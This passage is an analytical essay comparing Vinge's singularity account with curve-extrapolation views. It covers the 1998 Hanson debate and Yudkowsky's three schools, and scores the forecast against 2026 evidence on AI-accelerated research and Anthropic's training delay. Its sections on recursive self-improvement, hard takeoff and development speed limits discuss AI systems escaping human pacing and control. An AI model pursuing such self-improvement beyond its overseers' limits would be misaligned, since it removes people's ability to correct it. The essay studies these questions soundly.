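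The table compares the two accounts in their simplest forms.

| | Rising curves | Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Speed, population, output or computing power per dollar | None directly; what counts is whether any mind surpasses people's |
| Cause of the break | Growth that keeps accelerating | Minds more intelligent than people begin to drive progress |
| Method of dating | Extend the curve until it goes vertical or crosses a chosen level | Estimate when hardware will match the brain, and allow for software and other routes |
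| Why foresight fails | Change comes faster than people can follow | People cannot think what the new minds think |
| What would refute it | Growth drops below the curve and stays there | Hardware far exceeds the brain for decades and no superhuman mind appears, or one appears and forecasts work as well as before |

The curve account is easier to refute than Vinge's. Von Foerster's formula gave a population for every year, so demographers could see when it was wrong. Vinge's account has no agreed test for a superhuman mind and no limit on how long software may lag behind hardware. His range of 2005 to 2030 sets a deadline, but someone could give up the dates and still accept the rest of the account.

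In 2005 Vinge listed symptoms of failure. Large software projects would keep failing, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and software would be too poor to support radical hardware research. These are worth watching for, but a recession could also weaken demand for hardware, and large software projects have always failed often.

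### One break without the other

Engineers might build Drexler's assemblers without anyone building a mind better than a person's. If industrial output then doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year, and a graph of it would look almost vertical. People would still design every product, and other people could still understand the designs. Bostrom doubted that such manufacturing would bring a singularity without superintelligence, because the design work would be so hard. Vinge agreed, and expected the design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off, as in Stent's golden age.

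The opposite case is a superhuman mind that has no visible effect on the graphs. Vinge mentioned in 1993 that somebody might build a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware if they accepted that it would be "literally slow". He thought this far-fetched, but a slow mind could in principle have ideas no person could ever have. If a single such machine thought at a hundredth of human speed, it would get through less than four days' worth of thinking in a year, and output, population and the price of computing would carry on as before. But if a government took its advice, nobody else could predict what that government would do next.

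Mathematical objections to the curves therefore do little to weaken Vinge's account. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, argued in 1998 that adding a simple "resistive term" to the equation can prevent any singularity. In the equation for hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², for example, subtracting rx³ stops growth at x = k/r. Vinge replied that he would be interested to see what form the resistance took, and that his version did not require anything to become infinite. If growth levelled off well above the human level, the world could still be run by minds that people could not understand.

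Vinge told another commenter, Peter McCluskey, that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion of infinity. He rather liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", but worried that it sounded religious.

### What Vinge kept from the curves

Vinge still needed the curves to predict when the singularity would happen. Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* describes a talk Vinge gave in February 1995 to the San Diego chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery. Vinge said that exponential growth in any single process eventually saturates, and often collapses, as animal populations do when they outgrow their food supply. He described technologies that keep improving as "a superposition of saturating curves", the same chain of S-curves as in his 2005 slides. He expected the trends in computing to continue for another three decades.

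If each technology's ceiling is ten times that of the one before, the newest technology accounts for about nine tenths of the sum by the time it matures. The whole curve therefore flattens almost at once if no successor arrives.

An example in Broderick's account shows how misleading a rising curve can be. The number of computers on the internet was supposedly growing by 30 per cent a month and could keep doing so for a long time. At that rate, the roughly five million machines then connected would have outnumbered the world's people in little more than two years. The actual number was doubling about once a year.

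In the talk, Vinge also tied the event only loosely to its date. He took Penrose's argument about unknown physics in the brain seriously, but answered that if neurons use such physics, engineers can learn to use it too, perhaps after some extra decades of work. That delay would not postpone a singularity defined as a point on the hardware curve, because hardware would reach that point on schedule without superhuman intelligence appearing.

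Ten years later Vinge was still using hardware in the same way. In April 2005 he described four scenarios to an audience of programmers, three of them based on the future of hardware. If growth collapsed, the machines would stop. If it saturated, people would be stuck with old software forever. If it continued "at least long enough to create our post-human successors", there would be a singularity. The fourth scenario, a world of total electronic policing, was not tied to a particular hardware trend. The third scenario requires hardware growth only until the successors appear.

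That September, Vinge asked what the "killer app" would be if computing kept improving exponentially for a few more decades. His answer was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. He assumed exponential growth and expected superhuman intelligence to result from it. His reading list for the talk included a paper in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette look for a finite-time singularity in population and economic data. Vinge noted that they had come upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

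Alexander Chislenko, one of the 1998 commenters, gave a good reason to distrust any forecast that relies on hardware. He argued that people pay most attention to whatever quantity is "just about to peak". They had watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, moving on as each slowed or disappointed, and had then turned to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history had seemed to lead up to the quantity they were watching.

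Vinge accepted the observation but thought there was an "external, objective excuse" for treating computing as special, since powerful computation plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. Stine could give no such reason for singling out the speed of vehicles, because a fast vehicle does not help anyone invent a faster one. Vinge's answer is fair, but it depends on a link between hardware and intelligence that graphs of hardware cannot establish.

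### Do faster processors bring faster progress?

Hanson organised the 1998 discussion because conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any part of it closely. Twenty-one of the people he invited, including Good, Moravec, Drexler and Stent, sent no comments. After Vinge replied, an open debate ran from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

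Hanson wanted the debate to concentrate on timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might appear in the next billion years, and that their world would be very hard to imagine now. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years of their arrival. He had supported this speed with his comparison to evolution, in which faster simulation allows faster adaptation. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors, whether brains or computers.

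He objected that progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years even though human brains ran at the same speed. He also objected that computers became vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

In his comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson also argued that cheaper or faster thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which gives the economy a one-off gain but does not make it grow faster afterwards. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and cheap thinking doubles its output once, it reaches every later level about 23 years early, but its line on logarithmic paper has the same slope as before. Hanson pointed out that average scores on intelligence tests had risen steadily for decades without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, yet chips had not begun to improve any faster, because the designs had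 also become harder.

Hal Finney gave the best reply to the second objection. He suggested that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to show up in the figures. Suppose they do a thousandth of it, and their contribution doubles every two years while people's stays the same. After ten years the total has risen by 3 per cent, which nobody would notice. After twenty years it has doubled, and after forty it is about a thousand times as large. Computers could therefore have little effect for a century and a very large one later, although this does not show that economic output would rise with the total.

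Hanson's other objection is weaker than it looks. It shows that progress can speed up without faster processors, but faster processors might still help.

Hanson replied to Finney that computing power doubling every two years might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario. But an economy that doubled every two years would grow by 41 per cent a year, more than twice the rate Nordhaus later used to define a singularity. By this stage Hanson and Finney were disagreeing about how extraordinary the growth would be.

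Hanson didn't expect growth to stay steady forever either. Earlier that year, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had described an economy with two modes. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for spending now rather than later limits investment, while in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits it. Hanson estimated from historical trends that the switch to the fast mode might come in about a century and a half, more than a hundred years after Vinge's latest date.

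Max More argued that a superhuman mind would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He also pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected a surge in progress that would stop well short of a singularity. Vinge still thought the transition would be very fast, but he hoped to be wrong, because a slow one would be "ever so much safer".

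Vinge did not defend a particular rate of progress. He fell back on the two claims he had made in his replies, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that the progress it produced would be harder to understand. Neither claim is about speed. Hanson then gave up, concluding that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were not part of his concept and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. Yudkowsky, who thought Vinge was right, made a similar complaint in a message that Hanson quoted. He called Vinge's idea too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge.

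During the debate Vinge also ranked four possible outcomes. He thought a very abrupt takeoff was the most likely, followed by no singularity at all because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Amplified human intelligence and a gentle merging of humanity with its machines tied for third. Nobody could derive this ranking from a trend, since the same hardware curve leads up to all four outcomes.

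Hanson was right that this left the speed of the transition, the most startling part of the forecast, with very little support. The evolutionary comparison makes a fast transition conceivable, but it contains no estimate of how much faster progress would become.

### Unknowable, or only harder to predict?

The critics also objected to Vinge's 1995 remark to *Wired* magazine, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, that things would be "completely unknowable" after the singularity. Hanson complained that the word had become a mental block, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to think further ahead. Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it a good one, because they couldn't tell what any action would lead to.

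Several participants gave examples of things people could know. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain, as long as there are grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others. He also thought people could discover limits on future machines well before anyone knew how to build them. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only physics available since the 1920s. This extends Drexler's argument from physical law by showing that even well-known laws can have consequences people have yet to work out.

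Bostrom went beyond physics and argued that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the people likely to build one and ask what they would want. This would narrow the possibilities considerably if makers could reliably choose a machine's values. But if the decisive step took the researchers by surprise, as Vinge expected, they might not have chosen its values at all.

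Finney considered the popular comparison of people with insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and this rule serves them fairly well although they understand nothing about us. He concluded that people might likewise predict superhuman minds in a few crude respects. The example also supports Vinge, because the ploughing of meadows has harmed butterflies most, and avoiding large animals does not protect them from it.

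Michael Lorrey suggested that "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity", because people whose minds improved along the way would see further as they went and never reach a point where their vision failed. Vinge agreed that an improving mind might see things this way. But he expected a change on the scale of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. He compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child.

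Vinge had already conceded that he had no decisive argument for complete unknowability, and Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean it literally. Vinge even wrote that if the transition turned out to be slow, speculating about superhuman minds, as Hanson wanted, would be "a matter of life and death".

The disagreement resumed when Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, told an audience that events after the singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The comparison in the 1998 debate had been with a goldfish. Vinge added that this made long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition".

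Vinge's account differs from the picture of rising curves even if it makes only the weaker claim that superhuman progress would be harder to understand. People who fall behind a rising curve can hope to catch up if progress slows. If they fall behind because the minds making the decisions are hard to understand, slower progress gives them more time to study those minds, but they may still not understand them.

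### Broderick, Kurzweil and the return of the graph

Broderick's book *The Spike* (1997) recombined the two accounts. He chose the title because a graph of exponential progress looks like a spike, but he also used the word for the point at which the future becomes opaque. In the 2001 edition, which *Excerpts from The Spike* reproduces, he doubted the graph and asked whether such curves were "no better than an arbitrary choice of curve" drawn through unrelated points. He provisionally rated the idea of scientific progress rising towards a singularity as 5 on a ten-point scale of what he called bogosity.

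In Broderick's favourite evidence, the apparent rate of growth depends heavily on which quantity is measured. Between January 1998 and June 1999, the length of the largest known prime number little more than doubled, from about 909,500 digits to more than two million. Broderick found it more shocking to measure the number itself, which doubled every eleven seconds on average. He took the record as a sign that Moore's law was holding up, but neither figure measures the speed of chips, because volunteers found the primes by pooling their home computers.

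Broderick also reported a prediction by Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert, that the singularity would arrive before May 2006. Clemmensen admitted that nobody could rationally make such a prediction ten years ahead, because most of the change would come in the final year. Hyperbolic growth behaves this way close to its date T, as does extremely fast exponential growth. By contrast, a quantity that doubles every two years gains only 29 per cent of its final level in the last year.

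Ray Kurzweil relied much more on rising curves. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, called the singularity "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", while admitting that mathematically there was "no discontinuity, no rupture". In his account, each technology follows an S-curve and is then replaced by another, and the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He found that the doubling time for computers had fallen from three years, before 1950, to two years and then to one. Moravec had seen a similar shortening of the doubling time in 1998, but it did not last.

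Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made this version famous. In the passage that MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes, he defines the singularity as a future period when technological change will be so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition covers the pace and impact of change but does not mention superhuman minds.

Ray Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every ten years, the total reaches 20,000 only when each whole decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly through each decade, the total is about 14,800. Neither figure can be tested, because nobody has a way to measure a year of progress.

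Kurzweil's date for the singularity was 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he seems to have reached it by extrapolating hardware trends and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) says the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He chose that level himself. He assumed that the power of information technology doubles about every year, so a level a thousand times lower would have given 2035, and one a thousand times higher 2055.

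Kurzweil's account also includes intelligence. In the same set of answers, he said machines would gain access to their own designs and improve them in an ever faster cycle, until "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". Like Vinge, he compared the singularity to a black hole, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought people could reason about life after the singularity, just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there.

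He was confident about overall trends even though he could not predict single inventions. He compared technology to a gas, whose pressure physicists can calculate although they cannot follow any one molecule. But the simple gas laws fail when the gas condenses into a liquid. The change Vinge expected is more like condensation, because the inventors themselves would be different.

Vinge treated Kurzweil's future as one of several possible singularities. In his September 2005 slides, he listed the books by Kurzweil and Moravec under soft takeoffs and "Blood Music" under hard ones, which might have no obvious precursors. A rising curve could help people anticipate a soft takeoff, but it would be nearly useless for anticipating a hard one.

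By 2007 the two accounts were hard to separate even in reports of Vinge's own words. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarised the flatworm talk as a forecast that "self-accelerating technologies" would speed up until nobody could know what lay on the other side, with artificial intelligence driving the change. The definition in Vinge's slides for the talk doesn't mention acceleration, only creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Vinge may well have said more than he put on the slides, but a reader of the summary would think the acceleration was his main point.

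### Three schools

Yudkowsky objected to this mixing of ideas in a short essay. MIRI (2007), the research institute he co-founded, posted it on its blog on 30 September. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, which date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
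| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict what such minds will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Better minds can build still better minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and the result is a rapid rise to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. LessWrong, the forum he later founded, still uses this division to explain the term. Yudkowsky also called the event horizon the original meaning and said Vinge had coined the word. Vinge did give the word that meaning, but Vinge himself said that von Neumann had used it first, in a different sense.

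The core claims are compatible, but saying they support each other slightly overstates the connection. A world could have accelerating change without ever producing a superhuman mind. It could also produce a superhuman mind that took a century to design a slightly better one, which would satisfy the event horizon's core claim without anything like an intelligence explosion.

Someone who extends Moore's law to describe the world of 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will not disturb the trend, and so cannot also believe that such minds are unpredictable. A forecaster can avoid this conflict by extending the curve only to the date when the minds appear, as Vinge did.

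Smooth curves and an explosion conflict less than Yudkowsky suggested. An explosion would break an exponential trend, but a hyperbola is just as smooth and could describe the explosion itself. A forecaster could then, in principle, date the explosion from the curve, but decades of data might not be enough to tell a hyperbola from an exponential, as the example with e = 0.1 showed.

The conflict between the event horizon and the explosion is the hardest to resolve, and Yudkowsky did not spell it out. The claim that each mind will build a better one is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do. If nobody can make such predictions, nobody can know that the second machine would want to build a third. In *Marooned in Realtime*, slightly superhuman people found their predecessors' greatest projects boring, and they might have found building better minds boring too. Anyone who believes in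 an explosion therefore has to give up the claim that superhuman minds are completely unknowable, but Vinge's milder claim of 1998 is compatible with an explosion.

In the 1980s, neither Vinge nor Solomonoff fit neatly into a single school. Vinge's definition places him in the event horizon school, but he also expected an intelligence explosion and based his dates on hardware. Solomonoff gave the intelligence explosion its most explicit form, but his equations shared the first school's assumption that the price of computing would keep falling. He rejected the event horizon outright because he expected machines to improve forecasting.

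Drexler's account fits the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his argument from physical limits is incompatible with the strong form of the event horizon thesis. Moravec relied on a rising curve more than any of the others did, and he accepted the event horizon thesis only in part. Bear's "Blood Music" combines the intelligence explosion with the event horizon and does not draw on the picture of rising curves.

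Stiegler's 1989 story attributes to Vinge a definition of Singularity that belongs to the first school, the one that pictures rising curves. The same confusion annoyed Yudkowsky in 2007.

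## Vinge's forecast against events up to 2026

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a range with four years left as of 2026. He also described what people should expect to see before it arrived, and what they should expect to see if he was wrong. He died in March 2024, aged 79, so he saw language models come into wide use but not the events of 2026 that bear most directly on his argument.

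### Vinge's second thoughts

When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper for his 2003 notes, he found that Good had already made one of Vinge's favourite proposals. Good had suggested that people and machines might work together as a step towards the ultraintelligent machine, and might form chess teams. Vinge had hoped that such teams would do for intelligence amplification what tournaments had done for chess programs. Garry Kasparov played the first public match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Chess programs are now so strong that the human partner adds almost nothing.

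In his 2007 talk, Vinge turned the symptoms of failure he had listed in 2005 into a story. In it, some software projects fail so badly that they have to be abandoned, demand for faster machines disappears, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier prevents it from continuing. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

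Vinge sketched three long-term futures that might come after it. In "A Return to MADness", the great powers go back to threatening each other with thousands of nuclear weapons. "The Golden Age" resembles Stent's forecast, with a smaller and richer population that has thousands of years to catch up on the insights it missed while progress was too fast. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge thought these cycles much more plausible than the golden age, and wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth so that one disaster could not reach everybody.

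Vinge had not changed his mind about the main forecast, and still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". Someone could say this and still think the singularity less likely than not, for example by giving it a 30 per cent chance, catastrophe 50 per cent and everything else 20 per cent.

### Slower clocks and more processors

In 1993 Vinge wrote that if there was to be no singularity, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design of ever more complicated chips. Part of this seemed to come true on schedule, when processor speeds stopped rising as quickly. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 million cycles a second in 1993 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 billion in November 2004, a doubling about every two years. Intel had cancelled a version that would run at 4 billion the month before. The fastest desktop processors now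 run at about 6 billion cycles a second. At the old pace they would have reached nearly 8 trillion.

The obstacle was heat. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and the rate at which it switches. Engineers used to shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by about 30 per cent in each generation, which let it switch 1.43 times as fast. Its power use fell to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of what it had been. Its area also fell to 0.49, so the chip ran no hotter. In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling at around one volt, because at lower voltages transistors either switched too slowly or leaked too much current. With a fixed voltage, the same reduction in size multiplies power use by 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, and the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre.

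Manufacturers therefore stopped raising the speed and used the extra transistors to build more processors. Nvidia's H100 runs at under 2 billion cycles a second, slower than the Pentium 4, but has nearly 17,000 small arithmetic units working at once. It contains 80 billion transistors, compared with 3.1 million in the 1993 Pentium, so the number still doubled about every two years. Software does nearly all the work of laying out these transistors, since a person placing one a second without sleeping would need 2,500 years.

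The levelling off in hardware that Vinge feared didn't happen, but this supports his forecast less than he would have expected, because conventional design programs were enough to keep hardware improving. Transistor counts could have kept doubling for those thirty years even if no machine ever "woke up".

Vinge came closer on one detail in his 2007 talk. He expected simple, regular structures to be the last hardware to stop improving, and thought they would provide superb audio-visual entertainment "but nothing transcendental". Graphics chips have this kind of structure, because they repeat the same small processor thousands of times. Companies developed them for video games, and AI researchers later found them well suited to training neural networks.

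### Programming by teaching

The first symptom of failure on the 2007 list was that software would remain "the province of software engineering". In April 2005, Vinge had suggested that programming might instead become an exercise in evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology. Teaching is a fair description of how developers make a language model, since nobody specifies what each of its settings should do. This was one of his best predictions, and in 1998 he had proposed it as a test for whether to bet on the singularity.

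Murphy's Counterpoint, under which exponential growth in hardware produces only linear improvement in software, is harder to score because Vinge never said what unit of effectiveness he had in mind. The length of task that AI models can complete has grown exponentially, which seems to refute it. But if each doubling of task length counts as one unit, progress has been roughly linear, which fits it.

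### Higher and higher levels of work

Vinge also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until "true technological unemployment" arrived. In 1993, he saw the start of this trend in programs that did algebra and engineering drawings.

The 2026 evidence on AI's effect on employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. In France, permanent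 hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount.

The American and French findings would make sense if employers give beginners' tasks to machines first and keep their experienced staff. This could be the start of what Vinge described, in which truly productive work belongs to a shrinking elite, or it could be an ordinary adjustment to a useful new tool. Technological unemployment in his sense requires that people who lose work to machines cannot find other work worth paying for, and none of the three studies reports that.

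### Superhuman results without a runaway

By December 2026 there is strong evidence of superhuman results in some fields and fairly good evidence of faster AI research, but no evidence yet of the runaway that Vinge described. A machine can solve a problem that defeated every human expert without speeding up research in general, and faster research does not necessarily lead to a runaway.

One of the superhuman results concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which n switches must be set on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. For about 25 years, computer scientists had built many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm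 for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's method with no human input. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than n.

OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A strongly superhuman mind, in Vinge's sense, would have ideas that people could never follow. Here a machine found what people had missed for decades, and people then understood it well enough to simplify it. The episode fits Hanson's objection that people may be able to understand almost anything once a person or machine has found it.

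METR published two reports in November 2026 on AI research and the skills it needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that public models could complete, and found that it had risen from about one hour to 27 hours since March 2025. The models did worse on tasks METR set that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

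Epoch AI found the same unevenness in its own data. Progress has accelerated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but may not have accelerated elsewhere. Vinge's comparison with natural selection works best in those two fields.

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks give a misleading picture even of research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and if so, nobody can use the benchmark curve to date real-world events. If the gap were constant, real work would follow the benchmarks about a year and a half later,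 because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest rate.

METR's other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks at research directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They compared how fast the company's models had improved since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using a combined index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates.

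| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Central estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, without AI the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

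A runaway requires every improvement in the models to raise the pace of research again, for as long as improvements continue. Even if the central estimate is exactly right, a pace that doubles once and stays there only gives exponential progress with a shorter doubling time. METR compared just two periods, which isn't enough to tell whether the increase was a single step or the start of continued acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

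The report doesn't rule out a climb either. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, less than a year away. The extrapolation is indeed naive, because the public data can show little about the shape of the curve.

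Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed this threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

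The acceleration METR measured took about a year, whereas Vinge's hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours. It still surprised some of the closest observers. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. So far events look more like the start of a soft takeoff. This is weak evidence against a hard takeoff later, since Vinge expected one to have no obvious precursors.

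### A six-week delay

Vinge predicted that the singularity would loom larger over human affairs "until the notion becomes a commonplace". Good's idea of an intelligence explosion took about sixty years to get from a technical paper to a proposal for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, calls for speed limits on AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It follows a September essay that called for a slowdown. The new essay also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

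The delay tests Vinge's claim that competition would defeat any attempt at restraint. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Its stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

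Those figures show how hard it is for a company to slow down alone. Amodei's reason for not stopping altogether is similar to Vinge's. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. The estimate does not measure the delay's value for security and alignment.

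Another of Amodei's measures may have a larger effect. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if the leading developer did this throughout the transition, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants legislation to set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first. The group expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

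Unlike a single pause, a waiting period applies to every cycle of improvement, which is the kind of minimum delay that Ord analysed. Software may have no natural minimum delay, but a law could impose one. The law would have to cover every developer that mattered and every significant improvement, since a company might avoid the wait by splitting one big advance into many small ones.

Amodei also describes a form of competition that Vinge left out, in which rivals can push one another towards caution as well as away from it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He is an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce and have strong views.

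Vinge's claim has held up in its weaker form, since people who say they fear the outcome are still working towards it, and the pauses they choose are shorter than their lead over rivals. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. No such agreement exists, so nobody has yet tested the stronger claim that competition would continue even if every government understood the threat.

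### Has foresight failed?

Vinge's most distinctive claim was that existing models of the future would stop working. Forecasts about AI are a natural place to look for early signs of this, and many have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

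Other forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July 2026.

These errors differ from the failure Vinge described, in which people can no longer model what is happening. A forecaster who predicted 32 when the score was 94 used a wrong number in a model that still works. Everybody can agree on the score and what the benchmark measures, so the forecaster can raise the growth rate and try again. If people could no longer model events, such corrections would not help, and knowing more about AI would be no advantage. In Todd's results, the experts did better than the public, so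 knowledge still helped.

That ranking needs some caution, because people who always predict rapid progress will look accurate in any period when progress is rapid. Company leaders also have some power to make their own forecasts come true.

Secrecy also explains part of the surprise. According to Mowshowitz, the results of public models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Publishing the data would remove this kind of ignorance, but not the kind that comes from being unable to understand something.

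Todd's scoring could also miss the failure that Vinge had in mind. People can score only the forecasts that somebody has made, and they forecast things they can already describe, such as revenue and test scores. Such scoring would not have helped anyone foresee the bored inventors in *Marooned in Realtime*, and eighteen months of accurate benchmark forecasts would be little help in predicting a change of that sort.

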